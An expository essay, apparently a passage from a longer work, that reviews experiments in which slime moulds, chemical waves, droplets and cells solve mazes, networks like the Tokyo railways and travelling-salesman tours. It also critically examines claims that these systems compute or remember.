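In 1995, Oliver Steinbock, Ágota Tóth and Kenneth Showalter used a chemical wave instead. Tóth later worked on the original slime-mould maze. Discover's *Rat vs. Chemist* compares the wave to a brush fire. The reaction produces its own catalyst, as a fire produces the heat that ignites more brush, so the front keeps advancing along every open path.

The maze was a membrane about 3 cm square, soaked in the reacting chemicals, with parts cut away to form walls. As Adamatzky recounts, the experimenters started the wave by touching the membrane with a silver wire, and photographed it every 50 seconds as it spread at about 2 mm a minute. Because the speed is roughly constant, the time the front takes to reach a point gives the length of the shortest route there. In a ring with arms of 13 mm and 42 mm, the wave would take 6.5 minutes to travel through the short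 arm and 21 minutes through the long one.

To recover the route, one works back from the target, stepping each time to a neighbouring point that the front reached slightly earlier, until one reaches the start. A single wave provides the arrival times needed for every possible target. A later version used two waves, one from each end. A point lies on a shortest route if its two arrival times add up to the time a wave takes to travel from one end to the other.

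Discover reports Showalter's view that the wave "automatically gives you the optimal path". Adamatzky objects that a computer extracts the path from the photographs. The medium produces the information but does not use it, since the wave also runs into the dead ends and nothing travels back along the shortest route.

Adamatzky has also built a device that leaves a lasting record. A solution of sodium acetate crystallises outwards from the target, and the crystals' shapes show which direction the growth came from. These directions lead back to the target from anywhere in the dish, although here too a computer reads them.

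### One procedure for every maze

Adamatzky argues that all these devices carry out a procedure that C. Y. Lee published in 1961 for finding paths on a grid. Lee's algorithm labels the squares next to the target 1, their unlabelled neighbours 2, and so on until every accessible square has a number. It then moves from the start, repeatedly choosing the neighbour with the lowest number. The numbers fall by one at each step, so the path reaches the target in the fewest possible steps.

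Adamatzky (2017), in *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts*, calls the two parts of a maze solver a mapper and a tracer. In the droplet experiment, the spreading acid is the mapper and the droplet is the tracer. In a maze of copper tracks, an electric current spreads over all the routes but is strongest along the shortest, which warms by about 10°C and shows up on a thermal camera. Adamatzky groups the slime mould that fills its maze with the copper tracks, because the fluid in the mould also follows the path of least resistance.

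The comparison works best for the chemical wave, because its arrival time at each point measures the distance it has travelled. The wave started at the entrance rather than the target, but the shortest path is the same in both directions. The comparison works less well for settled gradients and currents. Lee's number for a square depends only on the shortest route from that square, whereas a settled concentration depends on all the routes. Lee's algorithm would choose the 10 mm route at the fork with the parallel channels, but the droplet would not.

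Adamatzky's own slime mould did not follow the algorithm exactly either. In this version of the maze, the plasmodium grew from one place towards an oat flake at another, guided by chemicals from the flake. His computer model always produced the shortest path, but the living plasmodium produced "just one of the paths".

Adamatzky himself doubts that any of these systems computes. He recalls that in 1910 Stéphane Leduc let drops of a chemical spread through gelatine until they met along straight boundaries, and presented the pattern as a model of living tissue. In 1996 Adamatzky and a colleague, unaware of Leduc's work, made a similar pattern and presented it as a chemical processor that divides a surface according to which drop is nearest. He concludes that "Nature does not compute" and that people read computation into it. If he is right, the shared procedure usefully describes what the devices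 achieve, but it does not show that a slime mould works like a droplet.

A gradient works as a map of a maze only if the walls block the signal as well as the traveller, which helps to explain some failures. Adamatzky's group grew plant roots in mazes with only gravity to guide them, and the roots often got stuck. Gravity pulls the same way in a dead end as in an open passage, so it gives no information about the route. *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* describes a computer model in which a cell following a chemical signal may get trapped in a corner if the signal can pass through the walls but the cell cannot.

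### Cells that drain the dead ends

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters placed a source at the target or started a wave. In *Seeing around corners*, Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020) instead filled their mazes evenly with attractant, so there was no gradient to follow at first. They used *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould whose amoebae live separately, and mouse pancreatic cancer cells.

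*Dictyostelium* cells move towards an attractant, cyclic AMP, and break it down with an enzyme on their surface. Cells entering the maze therefore use up the attractant around them while more diffuses in from ahead, which creates a gradient that leads them forwards. An open branch connects to a large reservoir, which keeps supplying attractant. A dead end holds only a limited amount, which diffuses out to the junction, where the cells destroy it. A short dead end is almost empty by the time the cells arrive, so few enter it.

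The time to empty a dead end grows with the square of its length, so a 600 µm dead end takes nearly six times as long as a 250 µm one. In simulations, fewer than 10% of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 µm, while about 40% entered those longer than 600 µm. A 50% rate would mean the cells had no useful information.

Tweedy and colleagues tested this with three mazes that shared the same correct path. The "simple" maze had three short dead ends, the "short" maze had dead ends half as long as the live branches, and the "long" maze had dead ends that matched the live branches except for the connection to the reservoir. They scored the choices at each junction over an hour as

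(t − f)/(t + f)

where t is the number of cells on the correct branch and f the number in the dead end. A score of 1 means that every cell chose correctly, 0 means an even split, and a negative score means that most went wrong. The simulated 10% and 40% error rates correspond to scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

Real *Dictyostelium* cells mostly avoided the dead ends in the simple maze, did worse in the short one and often went wrong in the long one. In the longer mazes, they split almost evenly at first and chose better as the attractant drained from the dead ends. They also did better at later junctions, where it had more time to drain. The cancer cells showed the same trend, although they took about two days instead of two hours. Moving more slowly should make them more accurate, but their attractant also spreads about ten times more slowly, which offsets the advantage.

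A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers replaced cyclic AMP with a version the cells could not break down, the cells made almost no progress. The *Dictyostelium* strain lacked a gene for producing cyclic AMP, so the cells were not following signals from one another.

### Mazes that mislead the cells

If attractant flowing out of a branch draws cells in, a dead end that supplies enough of it should also draw them in. Tweedy and colleagues built 16 mazes to produce such "mirages". In each, a path of about 800 µm led from the cells to the large reservoir. A side branch partway along led to a smaller well of attractant with no other outlet. The distance to the junction and the length of the side branch each took four values, from 150 to 600 µm.

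When the junction was 150 µm along and the side branch was 150 µm long, most cells took the wrong branch and the error persisted throughout the hour. This is because the reservoir was 650 µm from the junction and the small well was 150 µm away, so by a rough calculation, if both held the same concentration, the gradient towards the small well started out more than four times as steep. When the junction was 450 µm along and the side branch was still 150 µm long, some cells went wrong and then turned back as the reservoir's supply took over. When both distances were 600 µm, the reservoir was the nearer source and the large majority of cells chose correctly.

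Branching dead ends can mislead cells too. In simulations of the short maze with a slowly spreading attractant, more than half the cells went the wrong way because several dead-end channels near the junction together supplied attractant, while the correct branch had only one channel. The droplet at the fork with parallel channels would take the wrong path for a similar reason.

Tweedy and colleagues also designed an "easy" and a "hard" labyrinth with the same total amount of dead-end space. The hard one had fewer dead ends, but they were longer and more branched. Far fewer cells got through it, as the simulations had predicted. Yet the researchers found the "easy" one harder to solve by eye, so the features that make a maze difficult for people differ from those that make it difficult for cells.

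### What a living cell adds

A droplet can make its own gradient, as a cell does. In *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*, Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe one they built from two polymers, about 4 mm across. In acidic water it forms a porous shell and slowly releases one of the polymers, which lowers the surface tension. The droplet moves away from wherever this polymer builds up. The polymer cannot escape from a dead end, so the droplet tends to turn towards the open branch. *Dictyostelium* removes an attractant and this droplet adds a repellent, but both tend to avoid dead ends because little can pass between a dead end and the rest of the maze.

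The maze had 17 junctions and no chemical source at the exit. Across 60 droplets, an average of about 80% took the correct path on the first attempt at each junction, compared with 50% for guessing. If the choices were independent, only about 2% of droplets would get all 17 right first time, so nearly all must have corrected mistakes on the way. The droplets took an average of 321 seconds to reach the exit.

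Simulations suggest that droplets benefit from making their own signal when the exit is far away. In a maze with a shortest path of about 60 mm, simulated droplets that made their own repellent got out in 78 minutes on average, while those that followed a source at the exit took 191. Near the start, the source was too weak to outweigh random motion, but following it works well close to the exit.

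The main remaining difference is that living cells can control the signal. Tweedy and Insall (2020), in *Self-Generated Gradients Yield Exceptionally Robust Steering Cues*, point out that cells can lower an overly concentrated attractant to a level they respond to well, and can produce more of the enzyme that breaks it down. The droplet releases polymer from a limited store through a hardening shell and cannot make more. Groups of cells also spread out. When simulated cells met two equally good branches, the more crowded branch lost attractant faster, and newcomers entered the other.

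Uneven surface tension moves the droplet directly, whereas a *Dictyostelium* cell first compares how many of its receptors have bound attractant at its front and rear. It can respond to a difference of 1%. This difference could count as a representation in the modest sense that applies to a thermostat, because it stands for the gradient outside and the cell uses it to steer.

In both cases, the information about the route lies partly in the body, which makes the signal, and partly in the medium, where the maze walls shape that signal. But the cell's receptors detect only the local gradient. The mechanism doesn't require separate representations of the left and right branches, because the attractant in one of them is already depleted before the cell reaches the junction.

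## The slime mould and the Tokyo rail network

A slime mould needs only one tube to connect two food sources, and the shortest tube is best. When there are dozens of food sources, several aims conflict. The shortest network that joins them all has long detours and splits in two if any link breaks. Extra links reduce these problems but take more material. Railway planners face the same conflict. *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (Tero, Takagi and colleagues, 2010) compared networks grown by *Physarum* with the railways around Tokyo. The team included all three researchers who published the 2007 model in which flow widens tubes.

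### Food in place of cities

Tero and colleagues laid out a map of the Tokyo region about 17 cm wide, with the Pacific coast as one edge. They put food at 36 points that stood for cities and a small plasmodium at the position of Tokyo. Their photographs, published in *Science*, cover 26 hours. The plasmodium spread outwards as a continuous sheet and covered one piece of food after another. The sheet broke up into a web of tubes behind its advancing edge. Most of these tubes then disappeared, leaving a few thick ones between the food sites. Surplus material collected on a large extra piece of food outside the map.

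In another version, the researchers let the plasmodium cover the whole map and then added all the food at once, as in the original maze experiment. The networks were similar, so the order in which the organism finds the food seems to matter little.

Real railways also have to avoid mountains and lakes. Because *Physarum* avoids bright light, the researchers shone light on the parts of the map that represented high ground, and brighter light on the sea and lakes. The resulting networks looked more like the rail map.

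### Length, distance and broken links

Tero and colleagues scored each network in three ways. *Total length* stands for the material needed to build it. *Average distance* is the length of the shortest route through the network between two food sites, averaged over all 630 pairs of the 36 sites. *Fault tolerance* is the chance that the network stays connected when one random link breaks.

The baseline for comparison was the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that joins all the cities using only direct links between them. It has no loops, so breaking any link cuts off at least one city, and its fault tolerance is therefore zero. The table gives lengths and distances as multiples of the tree's.

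| Network | Total length | Average distance | Breaks that cut off part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Tokyo railways | about 1.8 | 0.85 | 4% |
| Slime mould | 1.75 ± 0.30 | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 20 ± 13% without the light, 14 ± 4% with it |

The slime moulds' networks closely matched the railways in length and distance but survived damage less well. A random break was three and a half to five times as likely to split a slime mould's network as the rail network, though Tero and colleagues call the railways only "marginally better" in this respect.

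The researchers also divided fault tolerance by network length, which gave about 0.5 for both the railways and the slime moulds. The figures in the table give 0.96/1.8 = 0.53 for the railways and 0.80/1.75 = 0.46 for slime moulds without the light. When the researchers simply added links to the minimum spanning tree, fault tolerance stayed poor. The slime moulds' score therefore depends on where the spare links are as well as how many there are.

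### Flow between changing pairs of sites

The 2007 model had one source and one drain, and usually kept one route. For Tokyo, Tero and colleagues filled the map with a fine mesh of thin tubes and drew two food sites at random at every time step. Fluid entered at one site and left at the other at a fixed rate, I₀. The conductivity D of each tube followed a rule that levels off, much like one they had tried in 2007:

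dD/dt = |Q|^γ / (1 + |Q|^γ) − D

where Q is again the flow and γ (gamma) takes the place of μ.

Tubes adjust gradually, so their widths come to reflect the flow over many draws. Each food site is drawn repeatedly, which keeps fluid moving through at least one tube leading to it. Tubes that lie between many pairs of sites get the most use.

Whether spare links survive depends on I₀. Suppose γ is 1.8 and two identical tubes run side by side. If they share a total flow of 0.2, each has a widening term of 0.016, or about 0.03 together, whereas a single tube carrying all the flow would have 0.052. A tube that gets slightly more flow therefore takes over, and the other disappears. If the total flow is 2, each tube has a widening term of 0.5, or 1 together, whereas a single tube would have 0.78. The response has begun to level off, so a small difference between the tubes shrinks and both survive.

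The full simulation behaved the same way. Raising I₀ added alternative routes, which shortened distances and improved fault tolerance but increased total length. Lowering I₀ or raising γ pushed the network towards the minimum spanning tree. With I₀ at 0.20 and γ at 1.15, the network closely resembled the Tokyo railways. With I₀ at 2 and γ at 1.8, it had nearly the same average distance as the railways and a benefit-cost ratio of 0.7, higher than that of either the railways or the organism. Since fault tolerance cannot exceed 1, that network was at most 1.43 times as long as the minimum spanning tree.

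A local rule can therefore produce the trade-off without any tube having information about the three scores. However, the researchers picked the settings that matched the railways, and they made Tokyo a cluster of seven food sites to reflect its importance. The program also picks pairs of sites from a full list, whereas in a living plasmodium only the rhythms of its own contractions drive the flow.

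### What counts as similar

The slime moulds' networks varied. Tero and colleagues report "a range of network solutions", and the share of damaging breaks differed widely between networks. The three scores don't measure which cities a network joins directly, so two networks could match on all three and share few links. Tero and colleagues judged the layout itself largely by how the maps looked.

Other measures could change the conclusion. *Stepwise slime mould growth as a template for urban design* (Kay, Mattacchione and colleagues, 2022) replaces fault tolerance with *vulnerability*, the increase in average travel distance when a link breaks. Four cities on a ring of equal links have perfect fault tolerance, because no single break cuts off a city. But a break raises the average distance between cities by 25%, from 1.33 links to 1.67.

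The researchers also supplied the coastline, the terrain and the positions of the cities. Every network in the comparison joins the same points, so some resemblance was inevitable. The shared points can't explain all of it, though, because the minimum spanning tree joins them too and scores very differently.

The headline of a Scientific American blog post, *Slime mold validates efficiency of Tokyo rail network*, overstates what the experiment showed. Resembling a slime mould's network would validate the railways only if the slime mould's network were known to be efficient, and the simulation had a better benefit-cost ratio than either.

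Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, cautioned that Tokyo was a single, relatively simple example and that other transport networks might not match as well. Her remarks appear in a blog's news round-up, *slime mould simulates railwaiy network* (2010). Later experiments with road maps gave mixed results. According to Kay and colleagues, slime moulds on a map of Iberia built networks that differed from the actual roads but performed comparably. On a map of Britain, the moulds rerouted the M6 motorway through Newcastle.

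The match for Mexico looked nearly perfect, but only after the researchers filtered the links. They first drew a Gabriel graph, which joins two cities if no other city lies inside the circle whose diameter is the line between them. They then compared only the motorways and slime-mould tubes that coincided with links in this graph, so the comparison left out any disagreement over links outside it.

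Kay and colleagues also came within 4% of real slime moulds' scores using a program that does not simulate fluid. Simulated particles move towards food and leave a mesh behind, and an ordinary calculation then finds short routes through the mesh. An adjustable setting controls how many links remain. However, the 4% figure compares each real network with the nearest point on the curve produced by varying this setting.

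Dębińska (2026), in *Model organism as boundary object*, examines how researchers arrive at such comparisons. A boundary object, in Susan Leigh Star's definition, is something that different groups use in their own ways but that keeps enough of a common identity for them to exchange ideas through it. Dębińska finds three methods of comparing slime moulds with people:

- *Analogy* matches the relations within two systems, as when length counts as cost in both.
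- *Metaphor* carries a whole story across. Adamatzky describes plasmodia as colonising a dish, which treats the land on the map as empty and leaves out the politics of building roads.
- *Equivocation* uses one word for different things. "Network" can mean the living tubes or the diagram that someone has drawn from them.

In Toulouse, Dębińska observed a project that used slime moulds to look for better internet layouts. The team prepared 700 dishes, photographed them after 48 hours, straightened the tubes into lines and checked the diagrams by hand. They left out odd behaviour, such as a slime mould leaving its dish and wandering around the incubator walls. Dębińska concludes that the similarity is "not assumed but produced in the research process".

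The Tokyo result is still not an artefact, because the lengths and distances are measurements that could have come out differently. But they describe the diagram, and as Dębińska notes, many different processes can lead to the same diagram.

### Shortest networks and good approximations

In November 2026, *Scientific American* reported that slime moulds beat mathematicians at complex problems. A summary by the news aggregator Goodlede, *Slime molds beat mathematicians at complex problems*, says that *Physarum* can solve Steiner tree problems, which have been among the hardest in mathematics for over 200 years, and gives the Tokyo network as an example.

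A Steiner tree is the shortest network that joins a set of points when extra junctions are allowed. For three cities at the corners of a triangle with 10 cm sides, the minimum spanning tree uses two sides and is 20 cm long. The Steiner tree has three arms that meet in the middle and is 17.3 cm long.

The Tokyo experiment is a poor example of slime moulds finding a Steiner tree, the shortest network that connects a set of points. The slime moulds' networks were on average 1.75 times as long as the minimum spanning tree. A Steiner tree is never longer than the minimum spanning tree, so the networks were on average at least 75% longer than the Steiner tree. Some of the extra length was in loops that kept the network connected if a link broke.

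Simpler layouts give closer matches. *Mechanisms Inducing Parallel Computation in a Model of Physarum polycephalum Transport Networks* (2015) describes a plasmodium that joined scattered oat flakes with a network approximating a Steiner tree, as did a simulated particle model. A thesis, *Applications to Biological Networks of Adaptive Hagen-Poiseuille Flow on Graphs* (2023), cites slime-mould networks that converged to Steiner trees, but also shows one with three food sources that settled on the perimeter of the triangle. In the 10 cm example, the perimeter is 30 cm, 73% longer than the Steiner tree.

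Researchers also sometimes blur this difference. *A Physarum-inspired approach to the Euclidean Steiner tree problem* (Hsu, Schaposnik Massolo and Schaposnik, 2021) calls the organism "capable of solving" the problem, although the paper's own contribution is an algorithm that simulates many merging slime moulds.

*The Power of Many* (2021), which presents an algorithm of this kind, notes that the Steiner problem is NP-hard. This means no known method always finds the shortest network without the work growing extremely fast as points are added. The hard part is guaranteeing, for any set of points, that no shorter network exists. A slime mould that connects a few oat flakes with a fairly short network has found a good approximation, which is much easier.

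### A salesman's tour on a chip

The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start, is also NP-hard. In *Remarkable problem-solving ability of unicellular amoeboid organism and its mechanism*, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2018) used a plasmodium, a camera, a projector and a computer to tackle maps of four to eight cities.

The plasmodium sat at the centre of a chip with 64 narrow lanes radiating over nutrient gel. Each lane stood for one of eight cities at one of eight positions in the tour. A branch that filled lane C1 meant city C came first, and one that filled H2 meant city H came second. Eight filled lanes made a valid tour if they included each city once and each position once. The lanes were all the same size, so the chip contained no information about distances.

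Every six seconds, the computer measured how much of each lane the organism filled and updated the lights. For each lane it added up penalties from the other filled lanes:

- 0.5 for a lane with the same city at another position
- 0.5 for a lane with another city at the same position
- a constant times the distance between the two cities, for a lane at the position just before or after

If the total passed 0.5, the projector lit the lane, and the branch there tended to withdraw. The constant was 0.0081 for the eight-city map, so a city whose two neighbours on the tour were 20 and 30 units away would get a total of 0.405, and its lane would stay dark. If another city was competing for the same position, that would add 0.5, and the projector would light the lane.

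Zhu and colleagues kept the constant small enough that the lanes of every valid tour, even the longest, stayed dark. The lights therefore break up invalid combinations but do not by themselves push the organism out of a long tour once it has formed. Distances matter while a tour is forming, because a long leg makes a lane more likely to light up.

The maps were random, scaled so that the shortest tour had a length of 100 and the longest 200.

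| Cities | Possible tours | Trials that reached a tour | Average time (minutes) | Best tour found | Average tour found | Average of all tours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 10 of 12 | 21.6 | 100 | 142.0 | 153.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 of 11 | 24.9 | 112 | 129.2 | 150.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 10 of 12 | 34.9 | 100 | 133.3 | 145.2 |
| 7 | 360 | 10 of 11 | 39.6 | 121 | 137.6 | 146.0 |
| 8 | 2,520 | 21 of 23 | 45.9 | 117 | 133.8 | 149.1 |

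The tours were 6% to 14% shorter than the average random tour, but still far from optimal. With eight cities, the average tour was 34% longer than the shortest, and about 520 of the 2,520 possible tours were at least as short. With four cities, at least one plasmodium settled on the longest of the three possible tours.

Bajpai, Aono and Kurian (2025) reanalysed the recordings in *Tracking and distinguishing slime mold solutions to traveling salesperson problems*, and do not claim to have solved an NP-hard problem. They write that the exact optimum has not yet appeared for six or more cities, but Zhu and colleagues list a tour of length 100 for six. They also note that exact computer programs solve real cases with thousands of cities.

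Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the time grew only about linearly while the number of possible tours grew far faster. But they measured the time until the system settled on its first valid tour, whatever the tour's length. They also left out the growth in the computer's work. Its table of penalties has n⁴ entries for n cities, or 256 for four cities and 4,096 for eight. This was a major reason why the running time no longer grew linearly when they simulated the whole system on an ordinary computer.

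### Which part did the solving

The computer supplied the distances, the rules of a valid tour and the meaning of each lane, while the plasmodium received only light or darkness. It usually grew into dark lanes and withdrew from lit ones, but sometimes it did the opposite, since a branch in the expanding phase of its rhythm could grow despite the light. These exceptions were useful because the system could have got stuck early in a poor combination if every branch had always followed the usual pattern.

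Zhu and colleagues argue that the search depends on coordination between the branches' rhythms. To test this, they added random noise to the camera's measurements in the eight-city task. The success rate fell from 91% to about 50%, and at the higher noise level the average tour was 147.8, close to the result of random choice. However, the noise was added to the computer's input, not directly to the cell. Worse measurements would also make the computer light the wrong lanes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the organism's contribution.

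Zhu and colleagues' own simulation weakens the argument further. It replaced the plasmodium with branches that grew at the same constant rate in dark lanes and shrank in lit ones, with independent random fluctuations. It still found reasonable tours for 10 to 20 cities, and the number of steps grew almost linearly with the number of cities. They conclude that other fairly simple physical systems could do the same.

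Hokkaido University's *"Electronic amoeba" finds approximate solution to traveling salesman problem in linear time* describes an analogue circuit, built in 2020, that reproduces the slime mould's search without the organism. ScholarPeer's *A Broken Rule Lets Slime Mold Math Solve Bigger Problems* (2026) reports that Yusuke Miyajima and Masahito Mochizuki simplified the simulation by dropping the rule that the branches' total length stays fixed, as if the body had a constant volume. This raised the practical limit from about 30 cities to 180. The remaining equation is equivalent to a small neural network with fixed, untrained weights.

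Bajpai and colleagues found that, before the living plasmodium settled on a tour, the branches that would form it contracted more slowly, more strongly and more in step than the others. By halfway through the period of light feedback, this pattern predicted every tour the organism went on to select. The pattern might reflect a choice forming within the cell, but some lanes were already getting more light than others by then, and light changes how *Physarum* contracts.

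The represented map in this experiment is in the computer. Each distance penalty stands for the distance between two cities, and the program uses it for that reason. But the program only works out which lanes to light, given the plasmodium's current shape. It does not compare complete tours.

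## Getting out of a U-shaped trap

A food gradient can lead an organism into a dead end if the scent passes through a wall that the organism cannot cross. The simplest case is a U-shaped barrier with its open side facing the organism and food behind the closed end. The organism follows the gradient through the opening to the closed end. If it only moves towards food, it will stay there, because every way out leads away from the food at first. A person would get out by looking at the barrier and working out a way round.

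Roboticists use the U-shaped trap as a standard test of navigation. Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested *Physarum* with it in *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*.

### Sugar behind a barrier

A crawling plasmodium leaves behind a thick, transparent mat of non-living slime. According to The Scientist's *Slime Mold Smarty Pants*, Reid and colleagues had noticed that foraging plasmodia seldom cross their earlier paths. To check whether the slime was the reason, they built a Y-shaped track of agar gel with identical food at the end of each arm, and coated one arm with slime. Of 40 plasmodia, 39 took the clean arm. When both arms were coated, the plasmodia crossed the slime and showed no preference. The researchers call the avoidance a choice because it disappears when there is no clean alternative, though equal repulsion from both arms would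 have the same effect.

The main experiment used dishes 8.6 cm across. The trap, a U of thin acetate plastic with a 5.2 cm base and 3.5 cm arms, lay on top of the agar. Glucose from a small well behind the base could spread through the agar under the trap, but plasmodia would not crawl over the dry plastic. The researchers put one square millimetre of plasmodium in front of the opening and photographed the dish every five minutes for up to 120 hours.

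Half of the 48 dishes had clean agar. In the other half, different plasmodia had already crawled over the agar for two days and covered all of it with slime, so a new trail did not stand out.

On clean agar, 23 of the 24 plasmodia (96%) reached the glucose within 120 hours. On coated agar, only 8 of 24 (33%) did, and those 8 took longer on average than the 23 on clean agar. Plasmodia on coated agar also stayed in the trap longer and travelled further, although they crawled at about the same speed.

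They spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered. This figure is less reliable than the success rates, because the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.042). It also includes the plasmodia that never reached the glucose, which had more time to cross their own trails.

Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the barrier to check whether the coating had made the glucose harder to detect. Fifteen of 16 plasmodia reached the glucose on coated agar and 12 of 13 on clean agar. Time, distance and speed did not differ significantly, so the coating hindered the plasmodia only when they had to get round a barrier.

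### A detour without a map

An animal can avoid searching the same ground twice by searching systematically, remembering the places it has visited, or marking them, according to *Amoeboid organism uses extracellular secretions to make smart foraging decisions* (Reid, Beekman and colleagues, 2013). A slime mould that marks its path with slime needs only a simple rule to escape the trap: follow the gradient, but avoid slime.

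Suppose a traveller moves across a grid one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and leaves slime on every square it visits. It moves to the clean neighbouring square closest to the food in a straight line. If no neighbouring square is clean, it moves to the one with slime that is closest to the food. In the diagram, S is the start, F is the food, # is the barrier, and the numbers give the order of the moves.

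```
 .   .   .   F   .   .   .
 .   .   .  14  13  12  11
 .   #   #   #   #   #  10
 .   #   .   2   3   #   9
 .   #   .   1   4   #   8
 .   .   .   S   5   6   7
```

After two moves the traveller is at the closed end, three squares from the food. The square behind it has slime on it, so it turns aside, here to the right. From there the only clean square is further back, and the same is true one move later. By move 7 it is 5.8 squares from the food, nearly twice as far as at the closed end. But it is now past the arm of the U, and it follows the gradient to the food, which it reaches on move 15.

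The traveller never compares the two ways round the barrier, and nothing in the rule refers to a barrier or a detour. It takes the detour because the only clean ground is on the side that leads out. This isn't the best route, since going round the barrier from the start would take only 11 moves.

Without the part of the rule about slime, the traveller would repeatedly step sideways at the closed end and then straight back. The same happens if slime covers the whole grid beforehand, because there are no clean squares to prefer. This matches the poor results on coated agar, but a third of the plasmodia there did reach the glucose, so the rule is incomplete. Unlike the traveller on the grid, real plasmodia can push out several fronts at once, and their movements vary, so some will probably find the way out by chance.

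The rule also fails if the inside of the U is only one square wide, because the traveller then has to step back onto its own slime. It now has slime both in front and behind, and it goes back in because the closed end is nearer the food.

Real slime moulds have a similar difficulty. Reid describes a follow-up by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues, who compared clean and coated agar in three types of maze. Detecting their own trails helped plasmodia in open mazes with scattered obstacles and in simple labyrinths with two decision points. It did not help in labyrinths with several long dead ends, where a plasmodium that had taken a wrong turn was slow to return because its own slime covered the way back.

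### Robots that avoid the past

Robots that react only to their immediate surroundings get stuck in U-shaped traps too. In one common design, the program adds an imaginary pull towards the target to an imaginary push away from each obstacle, and drives the robot in the resulting direction. Inside the U, the pull and the pushes can cancel out.

In *Avoiding the Past*, Balch and Arkin (1993) proposed a remedy for such traps, which they called box canyons. They gave a robot a local memory of the places it had visited and a tendency to avoid them, and reported promising results in simulation and on real robots. The alternative, having the robot build a map and plan a route on it, takes more memory and processing.

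Reid and colleagues took the idea for their experiment from robots like these. The main difference is that Balch and Arkin put the record in the robot's control program, whereas the slime mould's record is the slime it leaves on the ground. A robot can therefore check its record of a place from a distance if the program allows it, but a plasmodium apparently has to touch the slime.

Reid and colleagues also contrast the trap with the original maze experiment. In their view, a plasmodium that fills a maze has essentially built a map of it before solving it. In the trap, it can use only the gradient, the surface it is touching and the trail it has left.

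### Wider tubes after a meal

Reid suspects that memories outside the body evolved before memories inside it, according to National Geographic's *Brainless creature solves problems with memories of slime*. The trap experiment shows that a trail can serve some of the functions of an internal memory, but it can't show which evolved first, because *Physarum* is a living species rather than an ancestor of animals, and it also keeps a record of past events in its body.

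In *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, Kramar and Alim (2021) found this record by placing food beside a plasmodium that was crawling in another direction. Within 45 minutes, the plasmodium had reorganised itself to face the food. After about five hours, it had eaten nearly all the food and gone back to foraging, but a ring of thick tubes still surrounded where the food had been.

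To see how the ring forms, they tracked the 2,165 tubes of one network for 45 minutes after feeding it a pellet of dead bacteria. Some tubes near the food widened to as much as twice their former diameter, while many further away shrank. The new pattern took about 15 minutes to appear and lasted until the plasmodium started to move.

The widening of the tubes spread outward from the food at about 15 micrometres a second, the speed at which the flow carries particles through the network. At that speed, it would cross 5 mm in under six minutes. A pressure change would cross the same distance much faster, and a small molecule spreading only by diffusion would take more than a day. Kramar and Alim conclude that the food triggers the release of a substance inside the cell, and that this substance softens the tube walls as the flow carries it along.

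They also measured the drag of the fluid on the tube walls and ruled it out as the cause of the quick response to food. In the standard model of maze-solving, drag widens the tubes, and it may still do so over the hours in which a network thins out.

In Kramar and Alim's model, the stiffness E of a tube wall is

E = E₀ − δE × c/(c₀ + c)

where E₀ is the stiffness without the softening substance, c is the substance's average concentration, δE is the most stiffness the wall can lose, and c₀ is the concentration at which it has lost half of that. They set E₀ to 10 pascals, δE to 2.5 and c₀ to 10. A concentration of 10 therefore lowers the stiffness to 8.75, and a concentration of 40 lowers it to 8. A softer wall stretches more under the same pressure, so the tube widens.

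Fluid moves slowly near the closed end of a tube, so most of the substance stays close to the food. A stretch further along first narrows, because the softened part has taken up some of its fluid. It widens later, and less than the softened part, when some of the substance reaches it. The model predicts a longer delay if the tubes contract more slowly, because the fluid then moves more slowly. As predicted, networks that contracted every 100 seconds responded sooner than those that contracted every 250 seconds.

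This is good evidence that the flow carries the signal, but the networks' rhythms differed naturally and the researchers did not alter them. They also could not add or block the substance, which is still unidentified. They consider ATP the most likely candidate because a moving plasmodium has about twice as much of it at the front as at the back.

### How an old meal affects a new one

To count as a memory, the pattern of tubes must also affect what the plasmodium does later. The ideal test would offer food on the same side of two identical networks, only one of which had already fed there. No two plasmodia have identical networks, so Kramar and Alim looked at tubes that were already thick when they added the food.

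Thick tubes hardly shrank and soon recovered if the flow from the food could reach them quickly, even though the thin tubes around them shrank drastically. An even thicker tube far from the food lost about half its diameter, so thickness alone does not protect a tube. Thickness helps near new food because a thick tube carries the softening substance faster.

If a plasmodium finds food near the site of an earlier meal, the thick tubes there should spread the signal quickly and help the body move in that direction. Food somewhere else would tend to weaken those tubes. Each meal thus changes the pattern of tubes that earlier meals left.

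The evidence for this last step is indirect. Kramar and Alim treat the thick tubes as traces of earlier meals because feeding is known to produce such tubes, but they did not feed the network once and then test it with a second meal. A University of Bremen physicist quoted in Scientific American credits them with a mechanism for "something like memory", which is suitably cautious. How many meals a network can record is also unknown, and Alim told Live Science that this was a question for future work.

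### Is the trail a memory?

In *Memories without brains*, the philosopher Matthew Sims argues that the slime trail is a memory outside the organism's body. He starts from extended cognition, an idea Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in the late 1990s. On this view, a person who relies on a notebook for addresses has part of their memory in the notebook. *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (Sims and Kiverstein, 2021) extends the idea to organisms without a nervous system.

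Their argument begins with a broad biological definition of memory as a change in an organism's internal structure that results from experience and alters how the organism responds later. The trail also results from what the plasmodium did earlier and alters what it does next, but it lies outside the body. Defenders of extended cognition deny that location alone should decide whether it counts as memory.

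Matthew Sims supports this with the trap experiment, although he misreports one result. He writes that plasmodia on coated agar took ten times as long to reach the glucose, but the tenfold difference was in the time spent on ground they had already covered.

He also cites a 2013 experiment in which plasmodia crossed slime to reach egg yolk, a rich food. He takes this to show that new information can overwrite the memory, and that the organism weighs benefits against drawbacks. But the slime is still there after the plasmodium has crossed it, so the memory has not been overwritten. A strong attraction may simply have outweighed a weaker repulsion, as with the choice between lit and dark food.

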